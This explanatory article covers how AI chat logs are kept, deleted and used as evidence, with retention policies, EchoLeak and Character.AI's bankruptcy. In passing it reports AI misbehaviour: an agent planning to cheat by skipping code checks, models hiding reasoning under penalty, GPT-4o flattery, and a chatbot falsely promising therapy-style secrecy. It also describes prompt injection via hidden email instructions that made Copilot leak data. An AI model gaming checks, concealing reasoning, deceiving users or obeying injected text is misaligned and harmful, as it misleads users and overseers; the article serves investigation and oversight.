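# Chat logs as evidence: how conversations with AI systems are kept, deleted and disclosed after harm

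## What a chat log contains and what an investigator needs from it

A chat log is the stored record of a conversation between a person and an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. AI companies keep these logs so that users can return to old conversations and staff can trace faults and look for abuse. They become evidence when someone comes to harm. If a person died after months of talking to a chatbot, their relatives will want to know how it replied. Police investigating an attack will want to know whether the attacker used a chatbot to plan it. A company whose documents have leaked may suspect that they leaked through its own AI assistant. How much any of them can find out depends on what the log contains, how long it is kept and who has the right to read it.

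To determine what an AI system contributed to a death, an investigator needs to know what the person wrote and when, how the system replied, and whether its replies changed as signs of danger grew. The investigator also needs to know whether an automated filter raised an alert and whether anyone at the company read it. For an attack, the issue is usually whether the replies gave the attacker something usable that they did not already have. For a data leak, the investigator may need to know about events that nobody saw on a screen, such as which files the assistant opened and where their contents went. In all these cases, the investigator also has to ask whether a different system, or the same system with different settings, would have led to a different outcome. A log can't fully settle this, because the answer depends partly on what a person would have done, but without a log any answer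 is mostly guesswork.

### The transcript and the activity log

The simplest record is the conversation log, which contains what the user wrote and what the system answered, with times and account details. Users can see most of it by scrolling back through an old chat. The provider, the company that runs the AI model, can hold much more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the term "activity log" for a record of all the system's inputs and outputs, covering both the model and the software around it, such as filters and the code that connects the model to other programs. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with tools such as a browser or a bank account, but most of what it describes applies to ordinary chatbots too.

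The user's prompts show what the person asked for and what they disclosed about themselves, including any false reason they gave for asking, and the answers show what the system supplied. A transcript may not include everything the model received, because the software often adds material that the user never sees, such as search results or passages from files. An answer that looks like the model's invention may have come straight from a web page.

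System instructions, or the system prompt, are text the developer puts before every conversation to set the model's role and limits. They can help show whether the company itself told the model to behave as it did. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which users could not have identified from their transcripts alone.

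Many chatbots also store memory, which is a set of notes carried over from earlier conversations. An investigator can use these notes to see what information the model received besides the conversation itself. Someone's last conversation may look unremarkable even though the notes supplied to the model contained weeks of disclosures about self-harm. Because the notes change with use, a copy made a month later may differ from what the model received during that conversation.

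The model version and settings identify which system answered. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. If a family claims that the chatbot encouraged a delusion, it could matter a great deal whether the conversation took place before or after that date. Even internal records do not always show why a model behaved as it did. Ezell and colleagues point out that OpenAI could offer only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have done harm in combination.

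Many models write out reasoning text before they answer, often where the user can't see it. This text can show whether a warning sign in the prompt came up in the reasoning that led to the reply. In one test, an OpenAI agent openly wrote out a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But the text does not always match the process that produced the answer, and OpenAI's researchers found that penalising models for such reasoning can lead them to hide it. An investigator should treat the text as a lead and check it against what the system did.

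Tool calls record actions outside the conversation, such as searching, making a payment or opening a file. When an agent causes harm, the harmful act is often one of these calls.

Filter scores show whether the provider's safety software detected anything at the time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of this software. Fast filters screen prompts and answers as they pass, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews look for patterns across many logs. Staff then sort real problems from false alarms, and the record of that review shows who at the company knew what, and when. A clean score is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The paper cites a study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud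 services.

Timestamps may be the most useful item in a chat log. An investigator can use them to put the other items in order and to match the log against phone records, camera footage or the date of a software update.

### What a real log looks like

Few logs hold all of this in one place. Microsoft publishes a list of the fields in its Copilot audit logs for business customers. Each entry identifies the user, the time and the application, and lists the files and emails that Copilot accessed, with the type of access. It can also give the plugins and the model's name and version. Flags mark suspected jailbreaks (attempts to talk the model out of its rules) and suspected prompt injections (instructions that an outsider has hidden in material the model reads). Messages appear only as identification numbers. Microsoft says that audit logs for assistants that customers build in Copilot Studio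 also refer to the transcript without including its text.

This design is deliberate. Microsoft calls it "metadata-first" in a 9 June 2026 post introducing a playbook for investigators. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the playbook refers anyone who needs the content of prompts, answers or memory to separate compliance tools. It also warns that a jailbreak flag is a potential signal and does not confirm an attack. An investigator with only the audit log could therefore list the documents Copilot opened for an employee on a given afternoon, but could not see what the employee had asked.

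The list of documents can also be incomplete. In August 2025 Zack Korman described how Copilot could use a file without the file appearing in the audit record. Microsoft fixed the problem, and in a test reported in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the files were listed correctly. In records from before the fix, a missing file name does not prove that Copilot did not use the file.

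A less obvious problem arises when every item in a log survives but the links between them are lost. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, studied saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. In one run, the agent read a bill containing an account number, then sent money to that account and cited the label "in-3" as its basis. The log proves that the number appeared in the bill, but it can't prove that the agent cited the bill unless someone has kept the table that links "in-3" to that file.

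Yun and colleagues drew 64 cases from such runs and had AI models investigate them with and without the table. In 28 cases, it was impossible to determine what the agent had cited without the table. One of the models, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of those cases, and 22 of its guesses matched the full record. A reader of its report could not have told those 22 from the other four. The results improved with the table, but even then they showed only what the agent cited, which may differ from what caused the payment.

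### Which record tests which cause

Accident research in fields such as aviation treats a failure as the result of a chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues apply this idea to AI incidents and sort the causes into three groups. System factors are fixed features of the product, namely its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the software around the model). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the system handled the task, such as overlooking an input, misreading its significance, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use this term to describe outputs and behaviour, without making any claim about a mind.

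One event can involve all three kinds of cause. If an agent sends private data to a stranger because of text on a web page, poor screening of inputs is a system factor, the page is a contextual factor, and treating the page's text as an order is a cognitive error. The division is useful because each cause needs a different fix from a different party. The table below summarizes the paper's account of which records help to test which causes.

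| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Yes | | |
| User prompts | | Yes | |
| Outside material the model read | | Yes | |
| Logs of filters and other scaffolding | Yes | | |
| Reasoning text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timestamps, identifiers, location | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | | |
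| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |
| Model version and settings (mainly for re-runs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user's transcript contains the prompts, the answers and perhaps some timestamps. The provider holds almost all the information that would expose a fault in the product. The scheme is a reasoned proposal, but nobody has yet tried it on a large set of real cases. It also seems too strict in giving user prompts no role in testing for cognitive errors, since an investigator needs to see a request to tell whether the system misread it.

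### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs that can read a user's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee a message containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant could read that email along with other material and send internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image, so the transcript, the only record an ordinary user can consult, would have looked harmless.

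The official public description of the flaw is only one sentence long in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. According to that sentence, the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The entry lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

Ezell and colleagues could fill in only part of each category from such advisories and Aim Labs' published research. On the system side, Copilot's scaffolding had stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but its design was not public. The context included a malicious email, but it was poorly understood which emails would trigger the failure. On the cognitive side, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more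 clearly might fix the first fault but do little for the second. To determine which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the output and the reasoning text. To judge whether the repair was adequate, they would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences.

Reddy and Gujral later described more fully which safeguards the attack got past, so outsiders learned more about the system factors. But their account is not based on any reasoning text, and both cognitive explanations remain possible.

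Investigators also need logs to determine whether the flaw harmed anyone. Reddy and Gujral report Microsoft as saying it had no evidence of real attacks. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page makes the stronger claim that Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. The difference matters because the attack evaded the filter for prompt injections, so a search for flags would have found nothing whether or not anyone had used the attack. Only the emails and Copilot's outputs could show whether an attack had occurred.

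### Why nobody can simply run the conversation again

An investigator who has a transcript might try to reproduce the harmful answer by typing the same words into the same chatbot. If that worked, the investigator could also change one thing at a time, such as removing the stored memory, and see whether the harmful answer disappeared.

One obstacle is that the same prompt can lead to different answers, because a language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and the software usually draws from them at random. If a system gives a dangerous reply to a certain message one time in fifty, twenty re-runs would all come out clean about two times in three, and the company could truthfully report that it had failed to reproduce the problem. A setting called temperature can in principle be lowered until the randomness is gone, and a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable.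 Yun and colleagues used both where they could, but caution that neither guarantees identical output from a model running on a provider's servers. In one case they hoped to test whether removing a suspect input would prevent an unauthorised action. The action did not occur in two unchanged re-runs or in two with the input removed, so they could not tell whether the input mattered. Two clean runs are very little evidence in any case, because an action that recurs half the time would be absent from both one time in four.

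Long conversations are harder to re-run because once a new answer departs from the original, the user's next message no longer fits. An investigator can avoid this by giving the model the recorded conversation up to the disputed point and generating only the next answer, many times. The rate of harmful answers, say 3 in 1,000, can be useful evidence of how prone the system was to the failure. But it describes the original system only if the test uses the same model version and hidden inputs, and a transcript doesn't include either.

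Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the conclusions an investigator can draw depend above all on their level of access. White-box access includes the model's internals and training data, which its owner has. Grey-box access includes the logs, system prompts, tool records and document stores of a deployed system, but not the model. A business that builds on another company's AI typically has this level of access. Black-box access, which is at most what a family with a saved transcript has, is limited to inputs, outputs and outward behaviour, and anything further depends on the provider's cooperation.

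Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm, working from its logs, finds that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. The provider compares the behaviour with the training data and traces it to poisoned examples. An outside regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harmful output but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what it read, and by then the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the firm's findings as medium confidence, the provider's as high and the regulator's as low. These grades are assumed for the example, and they say nobody has tested their framework on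 a body of real investigations. They also warn that tracing behaviour to training data in large models is approximate, so the provider's high grade deserves some caution.

The regulator's problem with the updated model is the one most likely to recur. A seized hard disk gives an investigator a stable copy, but an investigator who tests a chatbot through the public app may be testing a different model from the one that gave the harmful answer, with no way to tell. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. They treat this as a missing capability. A version name in a log is a weaker substitute because investigators have to take the provider's word for it.

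They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory are lost within moments. The assembled input, meaning everything the model received for one answer, usually disappears when the request ends unless the software logs it. Ordinary logs last longer, if anyone switched them on, and model weights and training data last longest. The people first affected by an incident usually have no access to the durable evidence and arrive too late to collect the rest. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and identifies recoverable traces at the various stages of its work. But it also describes the randomness of the model's decisions as a basic challenge for this kind of forensics.

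### What public incident databases can and cannot supply

The best known collections of AI failure reports are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. All three draw on news coverage, and the first two also take submissions from the public. Ezell and colleagues find that these databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that their framework requires. Journalists seldom have activity logs, and providers have little reason to volunteer them.

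This affects how the databases classify causes. One entry concerns Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, and lists the cause as "distributional bias". That may be right, but it leaves open whether the bias came from, for example, the developer's instructions to the people rating the model's answers, which a developer could correct. In another example, which Ezell and colleagues take from earlier work, the same self-driving vehicle crashed twice, once after braking unexpectedly and once after misidentifying a stop sign. A coarse scheme would classify both crashes as the same kind of event.

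The databases also differ in what they count. The OECD defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database also counts near harm as an incident. EchoLeak, which has no known victim, would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions but could qualify as an incident in the AI Incident Database. These collections are useful for spotting trends across reported cases, and Sidhu and colleagues credit them with putting outside pressure on providers. An investigator looking into a single death or leak can find similar cases in them, but needs the log to establish the cause.

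### Who may hold a copy

Several parties may have some version of the record. The user has whatever the app still displays, along with any exports or screenshots. The provider has its own copy and is usually the only party with the activity log, but it keeps these only for its retention period (the time before it deletes the record). Where an employer or an app maker pays for the service, that business customer may hold prompts, answers and audit records itself, and under some contracts the provider keeps almost nothing. Families tend to start with an unlocked phone or laptop and must ask the provider, or a court, for the rest. Police can search a device they have lawfully seized and use legal process to demand records from the provider, though what they receive depends on what the provider had already chosen to log.

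## How long consumer chatbots keep conversations, and what erases them

When a user deletes a conversation with a consumer chatbot, it disappears from the app immediately, but the provider erases its own copy later, on its own schedule. Until then, an investigator who finds nothing on a dead person's phone may still be able to get the conversation from the company. Afterwards, the text is usually gone permanently, unless the company kept a copy under an exception in its policy.

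### The published rules

The ChatGPT rules come from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, and OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Claude rules come from Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?*, and the Gemini rules come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 13 October, and the accompanying answers to privacy questions. The last column describes the new version of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app, released on 18 August 2026. "Not stated" means that these documents give no figure, though a company may have a rule elsewhere. Separate contracts cover business accounts.

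| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No automatic expiry stated | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Not stated |
| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days | Erased within 30 days | Number of days not stated | Not stated |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period stated | 72 hours | Not stated |
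| Deleted account | Erased within 30 days | Not stated | Number of days not stated | Not stated |
| Chats used for training | De-identified copies can outlast deletion; no limit stated | De-identified copies for up to 5 years, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Microsoft does not train foundation models on them |
| Flagged chats | No fixed limit for banned content or accounts | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed them; no fixed limit for other security needs | Not stated |

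OpenAI and Anthropic promise to erase deleted ChatGPT and Claude chats within 30 days, but neither promises to keep them that long, so a chat deleted on Monday could be gone by Tuesday without any breach of the policy. OpenAI also tells users that its support staff can't restore a deleted chat, so a relative who asks for help may be told that nothing can be done even if the text is still on a server. Archiving a chat hides it from the main list without changing how long it is kept, so a chat that relatives can't find there may still be in the archive.

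Gemini's timer deletes chats even when the user does nothing. If a person relied on Gemini for two years before their death and never changed the settings, roughly the first six months of chats would be missing, including the best evidence of how the reliance began. A user can also switch off the setting that saves activity, and the 72-hour rule then applies to all later chats. An investigator who finds a gap in the history needs to know what the settings were and when they changed, or they may mistake the gap for deliberate deletion.

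Some families could lose evidence as Microsoft moves Copilot users to a new app. The older app kept conversations for 18 months by default. Microsoft tells people who used it to sign in to the new app by 31 December 2026, because content that hasn't moved by then can't be moved later. If a user dies before signing in, their relatives may never hear of the deadline. Microsoft doesn't specify in its notice whether unmoved chats will be deleted from its servers on that date or only become inaccessible through the app.

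Even when a move succeeds, Microsoft turns each group chat into a one-to-one conversation with Copilot and leaves out the prompts and images that other participants contributed. If one member of a group had urged another towards self-harm, the victim's account would no longer display those messages. For chats in the new app, Microsoft's chat history guide covers how to find, rename and delete a conversation but gives no retention period, so families and their lawyers can't work out how long they have to act.

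### Copies that outlast the delete button

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete files that the user saved separately from it. OpenAI also lists saved memories as a separate item that users can delete, so a memory may remain after the conversation it came from is deleted. That memory probably preserves little of what the chatbot replied.

If a ChatGPT user allows training, OpenAI may keep a de-identified copy of a chat that is no longer linked to the account, and deleting the chat later does not remove that copy. Anthropic (2025) introduced its five-year retention period together with a choice about training, and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose. If a user who allows training deletes a chat, Anthropic will leave it out of future training, but the chat will still affect models already trained and training runs under way. Nobody can reliably recover a particular conversation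 from a trained model, so only the stored copy has any value as evidence.

Google sends some Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes everything. Families are therefore least able to find the copy that lasts longest. A relative with a screenshot could in principle ask a provider to search its de-identified data for a distinctive sentence, but none of these policies offers such a search, and a match would lack the account details that link the chat to a person.

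Rating an answer can also cause a company to keep a chat longer. Anthropic keeps the data connected with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years. If a Gemini user who has switched off saved activity sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of the preceding chats. It keeps what its teams review for up to three years, detached from the account. Someone who pressed thumbs-down after an alarming reply may have unintentionally preserved the best evidence of it.

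The most important exception covers flagged conversations, which a provider's filters or staff have marked as a possible breach of its rules or a safety risk. Anthropic states the most exact rule. It keeps the prompts and answers for up to two years and the scores its safety software assigned for up to seven. A score could therefore exist for as long as five years after the text was deleted. During that time, an investigator could learn that the software had rated a conversation as a violation but couldn't check the rating or see what the model had replied.

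OpenAI's policy is vaguer. It allows the company to keep banned content or accounts for an unspecified time, and to keep other data longer for safety and security reasons. Such wording lets a company keep a troubling conversation but doesn't require it to. All these rules also seem better suited to misuse than to vulnerability. Asking for help with a weapon breaks the usage rules and may well trigger longer retention, but confiding suicidal thoughts may break no rule at all. That conversation may therefore be kept for only the ordinary 30 days after deletion, even though it could be the main evidence about a later death.

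### A chat deleted on 1 March

Suppose a user deletes a long conversation on 1 March, and the provider purges deleted chats after 30 days. The user dies on 10 March. On 20 March the family gets into the account and finds a few harmless chats about cooking and coursework, with no sign of the deleted one. The provider purges the deleted conversation on 31 March. On 15 April it receives a lawyer's request to preserve everything connected with the account.

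The letter arrives 15 days too late to save the deleted conversation, but it can still secure the chats the user never deleted, any memory notes and separately saved files, and the account details. It may also secure usage data such as access times and device type. OpenAI keeps an audit record of requests to erase personal data, so with ChatGPT there might be proof of a deletion. An investigator might establish from these records that the person was using the chatbot late at night in the week before their death. The investigator would need another source for what the chatbot told them, such as a screenshot, an exported copy or a reply the person had pasted into a message to a friend.

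If the lawyer had written on 21 March, the company would have had ten days to stop the purge, and the whole conversation could have survived. In US law, such a letter notifies a company that a lawsuit is likely, and a company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant evidence. But the family would have needed to ask specifically for deleted chats, with no evidence that any existed. Under real policies, 30 days is also only a maximum, so the provider might have erased the chat on 5 March, before the user died, and no letter could have saved it.

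If a filter had flagged the conversation before the user deleted it, the text might last for up to two years under Anthropic's rule, so a letter on 15 April would probably be in time. Under OpenAI's policy, whether the flagged chat was kept would depend on whether the company had banned the content or account, or had found some other reason to keep it. The family couldn't tell from the account whether the chat still existed, so it would make sense to send the letter even after the 30 days had passed.

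If the user had never deleted the chat, the family could have read it on 20 March, and it would still be in a ChatGPT account on 15 April. But if the parents closed their dead child's account on 20 March, perhaps because they couldn't bear to see it, they would start the 30-day deletion period for everything in it. The provider could erase it all by 19 April, leaving it four days to act on the lawyer's letter.

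A temporary chat would be even harder to save. If the conversation had taken place in Gemini's temporary mode on 1 March, Google would normally have kept it with the account only until 4 March, six days before the death.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A retention period offers little assurance if the company that set it fails. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. On 4 November, the court approved rules for bidding on its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its logs matter more than most because several families had sued it over harm to their children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to one of its characters, and his mother's suit was the first of these cases to draw wide attention.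 Character.AI settled several of the cases in early 2026.

*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) explains that the assets for sale included the company's models, its training data and its users' private conversations. The opening bid was $10 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI named it as the first bidder, and that the judge would let the bid stand only if the bidder's backers were disclosed. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts in the data, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors.

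In a second article for the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the data included IP addresses, locations and "risk scores" as well as chat logs. If those scores came from safety filters, a buyer who took the chats but discarded the scores would destroy part of the activity log.

Much of the legal argument was about consent. Character.AI maintained that its privacy policy already allowed a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on which data the company could sell and on what terms. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia wanted one too. On 30 October the judge declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the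 company to consider appointing one.

Other bankrupt companies have relied on their privacy policies in the same way. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), published in the Harvard Law Review, describes how the cryptocurrency lender Celsius resisted an ombudsman by arguing that its sale would comply with its existing policy. In the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of the company's privacy statement since 2007 had warned of a possible sale, but that customers did not have to read it. OpenAI's current policy similarly allows the company to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy, and to disclose data to the other parties while they are examining the deal.

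Consent is weak if it rests on a policy that most users never open. It looks weaker still because, according to the states' filing that Jones quotes, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had told testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". A chatbot's promise doesn't change the contract, but a child is more likely to have read the promise than the policy. Jones also argues that the company may have built its models on data it had no right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether it did.

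The auction went ahead in December. Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports a winning bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data transfers to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

A sale like this probably helps preserve adults' conversations as evidence, since someone will keep running the servers. But investigators will have to deal with an owner that had no part in the original events and may know little about how the old filters worked. Minors' conversations are at greater risk because the sale excludes them, which leaves them with a company that is selling its business and will soon have little money or reason to maintain them. Erasing them would protect the children's privacy but may also destroy the best evidence of what the company's chatbots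 told them.

That evidence is still needed after the settlements. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* describes a suit in which the state seeks civil penalties and an order to stop the company from offering the technology. Some families may also not yet have connected a child's death with the app. Bankruptcy does not by itself end a company's duty to keep evidence for claims it knows about, but the duty is harder to enforce against a company with no staff left, and any fine would come largely out of what its other creditors are owed. A court could have a neutral custodian hold the minors' logs, with no access for the buyer or the company, until the time limits for lawsuits run out. Someone would have to pay for the storage, and a bankrupt company's creditors are unlikely to offer.

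### Whether to keep chats for longer

Longer retention helps investigators because people often discover harm late. In the example above, 36 days passed between the bereavement and the lawyer's letter, which is not slow for a grieving family. Providers may also keep logs for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company now keeps 30 days of prompts and answers for its most capable models, even for business customers who otherwise have nothing stored, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. The same reasoning applies to a person in decline, whose messages may look worrying only when read together. But this reasoning supports keeping logs for weeks, and justifying keeping everyone's for years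 would take much more evidence.

The risks of keeping conversations fall mainly on people who haven't been involved in any harm. Each extra month of storage gives a thief who breaks into a provider's systems more to take. Staff and contractors may also read the conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. That allegation has not been proven, but some providers disclose that people review chats. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and Microsoft offered users of the older Copilot app no way to opt out of review.

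Stored chats can also become evidence in disputes that have nothing to do with the people who wrote them. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because the New York Times and other plaintiffs wanted them for a lawsuit against the company. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) objected that the demand conflicted with its privacy commitments and rested on speculation about what the chats might contain. The objection has merit, especially where privacy law gives users a right to erasure. It also served OpenAI's interests, because keeping fewer logs leaves the company with less evidence to hand over to people suing it.

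If users delete chats at a steady rate, a provider that purges them after 90 days instead of 30 will hold three times as many deleted chats at any moment. Nearly all of these will belong to people who are alive and well and wanted their chats gone. But the longer period would have kept the conversation from 1 March until 30 May, so the letter of 15 April would have arrived in time to save it.

Keeping only flagged chats for longer would affect far fewer people, but it depends on filters that miss some chats, and it means keeping the most sensitive conversations the longest. A smaller reform would be to guarantee the existing 30 days as a minimum and let relatives who can show that an account's owner has died freeze the account without being able to read it. A freeze on 20 March would have preserved the deleted chat 11 days before the 30 days ran out.

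## Logs of business users: zero retention, customer storage and encrypted review

Some businesses arrange for their AI provider to keep none of their conversations, so the provider's retention period is irrelevant if something goes wrong there. OpenAI and Anthropic both reworked these arrangements during 2026 because they wanted to look for misuse across many conversations, which many customers didn't want to hand over. Both companies chose designs that leave the text under the customer's control, and in some cases the customer will have caused the harm.

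### How zero data retention works

Businesses usually reach OpenAI's models through its API, an interface that lets their own software send requests. By default, OpenAI logs these requests to look for abuse. The logs contain prompts, answers and data such as the output of safety classifiers, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in an IntuitionLabs guide for life sciences companies. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

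OpenAI offers two options to customers who want less logging, and both need its prior approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the customer's content from the abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. Zero data retention goes further, as OpenAI promises to keep no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. Customers who choose either option become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of them.

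The model still processes each prompt to answer it, and automated filters still check each request. If a filter detects something, OpenAI learns the type of activity, but its staff can't read the text that triggered the filter. A footnote in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one exception. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review and reporting. This exception covers only images, so if an adult used a customer's app to write grooming messages to a child, it wouldn't preserve them. Some API features, such as document collections that the model searches, also have to store data to work, so an investigator should ask which features a customer used.

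The provider can therefore offer an investigator little beyond account details, the dates of the contract and perhaps a record of alerts. Any other evidence depends on the customer's own logging, which can range from a hospital saving every prompt with the patient's record to a two-person start-up saving nothing. Zero data retention doesn't apply to people who use ChatGPT directly, whether or not they pay. But someone who confides in a wellness app may be talking to an OpenAI model through that app's business account without knowing it, and their family couldn't use the deletion rules for consumer chatbots to work out where to look for the logs.

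### The dispute over 30 days of logs

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The change also applied to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic wanted to detect the repeated jailbreak attempts described earlier, as well as espionage by states and campaigns that use stolen data to extort companies, all of which show up only across many requests.

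Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum. This is much better for evidence than the rule for chats that consumers delete, which sets only a maximum. A lawyer who writes within 30 days of a conversation can expect the text to still exist. After that, Anthropic deletes it automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. That log could matter in a lawsuit because it would show whether anyone at Anthropic had read a dangerous conversation, and on what day.

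In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers did object, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why. A firm that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports. Rules limit who may see each of these, and they don't allow access by Anthropic's reviewers.

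On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it said could detect patterns across conversations without letting its staff read them. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools might notice it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

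Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention until the new system was ready. The 30-day rule therefore lasted 12 weeks for the customers most opposed to it, though it remains the default for everyone else.

The two companies agree that checking requests one at a time is not enough to detect misuse, and some evidence supports this. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an Anthropic threat report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that kept no record of earlier requests would have had trouble connecting those sessions. But neither company's announcement gives the number of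 attacks that single-request filters missed and stored text revealed, so it is hard to judge how much storing everybody's prompts for 30 days would help.

### The roll-outs so far

OpenAI published a white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, on 22 September. A week later, at its annual developer conference, it launched "OpenAI Private Intelligence". 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, describes Private Intelligence as safety review without stored content, with an option to keep the model's processing private too.

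Anthropic had published a technical white paper on the risks and controls around its 30-day store. The store's replacement reached customers in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The new system is in public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow.

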